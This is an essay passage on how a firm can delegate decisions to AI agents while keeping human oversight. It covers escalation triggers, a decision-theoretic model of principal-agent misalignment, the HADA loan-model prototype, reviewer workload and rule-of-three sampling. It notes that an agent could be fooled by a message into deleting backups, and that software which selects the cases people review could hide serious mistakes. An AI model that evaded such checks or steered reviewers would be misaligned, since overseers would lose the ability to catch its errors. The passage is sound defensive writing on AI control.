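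Some triggers for escalation should therefore not depend on the model's confidence, such as the age of the weights, a security alert or a sudden rise in overrides. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. A firm can apply most of these checkpoints without using the model's confidence estimates.

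### How much misalignment a principal can accept

The escalation rule applies to one decision at a time. An organisation also has to choose which kinds of decision to delegate to software whose priorities never exactly match its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice mathematically. In its model, a principal is uncertain about an agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its values match hers) and its reach (which problems and options are open to it). She delegates if she expects to do better by delegating than by deciding herself.

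One of their examples has a principal, Alice, who may open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always does. Her agent, Bob, can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the three values. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But opening the box gives Bob either 4 more or 3 less than it gives her, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open. Letting him decide is then worth only 1.92 to her, slightly less than the 2 she gets on her own, so she should decide for herself despite his extra information.

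A learned priority mapping is in much the same position as Bob. It covers all forty queues at once, which no manager does, but its weights are slightly wrong. The firm should use it if the benefit of covering every queue is greater than the harm from those errors.

Universal delegation, in which Alice hands over every decision she might face, is far more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational only if Bob prefers one action to another whenever Alice would do so after learning exactly what he believes and wants. One exception is enough to break this condition. For example, there might be one situation in which she would want the patch first and he would want the login fix. Because universal delegation covers every possible choice, it would include a choice between two plans that are identical except that, in that situation, one starts with the patch and the other with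 the login fix. Bob would pick the wrong plan, and Alice would have done better to choose for herself.

The proof assumes that Alice could face a choice built precisely around the disagreement. This is reasonable for an AI system that runs everything, but much less so for software that only prioritises maintenance tickets. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against letting a learned mapping run the whole firm, but it gives little reason not to use one for prioritising tickets.

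Delegation in a limited context can work even without agreement. In another of their examples, someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is as likely as not. An agent that shares her values will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes it always rains after the higher forecast and never after the lower one, so she considers the agent far too cautious. These are her average gains at three prices.

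| Price of the ticket | Alice decides alone | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 50 cents | 0 | 25 cents |
| 90 cents | 0 | 0 |

Alice never loses by delegating to the agent, and she gains at middling prices. But they still disagree at 90 cents, where the agent always declines the ticket and Alice would buy it if she heard the higher forecast, because she would then be certain of rain.

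A person who can't be sure that delegation is safe for every problem has to compare averages. Herrmann and colleagues weigh the losses from each party's mistakes against the gains from its correct decisions, over the problems that party is likely to meet. Those problems may differ because the agent has access to some that the person doesn't. In a third example, Alice can open three kinds of box, and Bob can open those three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs, values and decision rule, but she averages 0.67 a box and he averages 1.90. She would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 from each box.

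More access can also make an agent more dangerous. An agent that holds the password to the storage system can reclaim space that nobody else can, but it can also delete the backups. A hard constraint removes the worst options, so the firm can accept somewhat worse alignment in the agent's remaining choices. This is a good reason to write the constraints before fitting the weights.

The model assumes that Alice and Bob have consistent preferences and maximise expected value, which real language models may not do. The examples are also very small, and a firm would have to estimate all the probabilities. It could learn some of them by trying delegation and recording the results. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning method found the better choice when the payoffs didn't vary too widely. They point out, however, that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. For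 example, a firm could accept a badly ordered queue while it learns, but not the loss of its backups.

### Changing an agent's targets by talking to it

Managers also need a practical way to tell the software what they want. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a design in which managers do this in conversation. The design surrounds an organisation's decision software with language-model agents, one for each kind of stakeholder, and a controller agent directs requests to the right one. In the prototype, the software is a decision tree that approves or refuses bank loans.

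In the demonstration, the bank's business manager tells HADA to aim for lower credit risk instead of more new customers, and HADA opens a ticket for the data scientist. He builds a new version that also uses the applicant's ZIP code, which reduces expected losses. He asks HADA to stress this gain in its message to the manager, to speed up her approval. HADA offers her further checks, but she approves the new version at once.

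A customer later notices the ZIP code in his paperwork and complains that using it could discriminate against poorer neighbourhoods. HADA checks the bank's list of sensitive attributes, which includes gender, religion, age and ethnic origin, but not ZIP codes. It refers the complaint to the manager responsible for ethics, who adds ZIP codes to the list and orders a version without them.

HADA also records that the business manager is accountable for each loan decision, although the software makes it, and that the chief credit officer is accountable for the bank's targets. An audit manager samples past decisions from a permanent log.

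Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta report that the prototype met all six of their design objectives, but the test was easy. They ran scripted role-plays and 36 simulated dialogues, with models playing the stakeholders. For the loan data, they added ZIP codes to a public set of 614 applications. They tested only two misalignments, the change of business target and the ZIP code, and acknowledge that using scripted scenarios in a single domain limits the results. The test is evidence that software can deliver a manager's instruction to the right place and log it. It doesn't show whether real managers would express their priorities clearly, or whether the system could handle hundreds of them.

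A data scientist also had to retrain the model after the conversation. The software firm can skip that step if its ranking software reads the weights as an input.

### A working arrangement for the software firm

People set the priority weights and the hard constraints. Software checks every queue against the weights, and people review plans and exceptions. Checking a random sample of the decisions that the software made alone tests whether it should keep making them alone.

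Software outside the agents should enforce the hard constraints, so that an agent fooled by a clever message still could not delete the backups. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that several responses to NIST called for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model.

The firm can estimate the human workload by guessing some of the numbers. Its agents start 1,920 tasks in an eight-hour day. Suppose the escalation rule sends 3 per cent of them to people.

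| Work | Amount each day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans | 40 plans at 5 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Reviewing exceptions | 58 decisions at 2 minutes each | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Auditing a random sample | 60 decisions at 2 minutes each | 2 hours |

The total is a little over seven hours, whereas checking every task would take eight full-time reviewers. The firm should divide the work among several people, since nobody reads carefully for seven hours.

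On the day of the breach, the lead engineer tells the software that security now comes first. The software proposes new weights and shows her how they would change the order of tasks. Once she confirms them, it re-ranks all forty queues. She also enters her ban on removing the idle servers as a hard constraint. If the head of finance still wants the servers removed, the conflict goes to management as an exception rather than being settled by an average that nobody sees.

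She should also send more decisions to people for the rest of the day, because the software's good record comes from decisions made under the old priorities, and nobody has yet tested it on the new ones.

### What 300 clean decisions prove

Suppose the firm draws 300 decisions at random from those the software settled alone, and reviewers find no errors. The true error rate may still not be zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be

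0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5 per cent. The firm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The general shortcut is called the rule of three. After n decisions without an error, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. If the reviewers find one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The firm can combine this with the escalation rule to work out how much evidence it needs before it lets software decide alone. A $40 review isn't worth having if the expected loss without it is below $40. For a mistake that costs $3,500, the error rate has to be below 1.14 per cent, so the firm needs about 263 decisions with no errors (3/0.0114).

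| Cost of an error | Error rate at which a $40 review breaks even | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 8% | 38 |
| $3,500 | 1.14% | 263 |
| $100,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 |

The firm should sample each class of decision separately, since a good record on $500 decisions is weak evidence of reliability on $100,000 ones. At 60 decisions a day, it can collect a sample of 263 in a week, but 7,500 would take about six months, and its priorities will probably change in that time. Wallsten and Oh Lam cite a response from Princeton researchers, who argue that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. By the rule of three, a firm would need 3,000 decisions without an error to support the lower figure and 300,000 to support the higher one. Checking the larger sample at two minutes a decision would take 10,000 hours. For some decisions, it is impractical to check enough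 cases to show that the software is reliable, so those decisions should stay with people or fall under a hard constraint.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 39 per cent of silent defects. If reviewers recognise only that share of errors, 300 apparently clean decisions put the limit at about 2.5 per cent instead of 1. The firm can measure its own reviewers' share by planting errors. Slower audits would raise that share, but at ten minutes each, 300 decisions take 50 hours instead of 10.

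Errors are harder to allow for when they occur together. The forty agents share one set of weights, so a change in priorities can make hundreds of decisions wrong at once. A sample of decisions from before the breach is almost useless for estimating the error rate that afternoon, so the firm has to start counting errors again from a new sample.

### If software chooses what people see

The main objection to the mixed arrangement is that people are no longer an independent check. The software selects the exceptions that people review, so a reviewer may spend her day correcting small mistakes while serious ones pass unseen. She may even trust the software more, because everything it sends her looks manageable.

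Reviewing a random sample of decisions answers much of this objection, provided the software has no influence on the sample. The firm should draw the sample after the decisions are made, using a separate program, and have reviewers write down their own order before they see the software's. Reviewers will then find frequent mistakes quickly. If the software gets 5 per cent of decisions wrong, a day's sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however confident the software was.

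The sample is unlikely to catch a rare mistake because it covers only about 3 per cent of the day's tasks. It would miss a single disastrous decision about 97 times out of 100, and even when it caught the decision, the damage would already be done. A 1 per cent error rate across 1,920 tasks also means about 19 mistakes a day. The firm can accept 19 slightly misplaced tickets but not a deleted backup, so irreversible actions need a constraint or a person's approval beforehand.

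A sample from the software's log also can't include anything that was never logged. If a customer's warning about the security hole sits in a sales manager's inbox and nobody creates a ticket, the queue will look correctly ordered without it. Reviewers should therefore also pick some customer complaints and incident reports from outside the system and check what became of them.

Random sampling prevents software from choosing which cases people see, but it can't make them recognise a mistake that their own rules allow. In HADA's demonstration, it was a customer who recognised the problem with the new loan model's use of ZIP codes. The model used them for every applicant, so an auditor would have encountered the problem in any decision she sampled. But she could easily have passed the decision as correct, because ZIP codes weren't on the bank's list of sensitive attributes.
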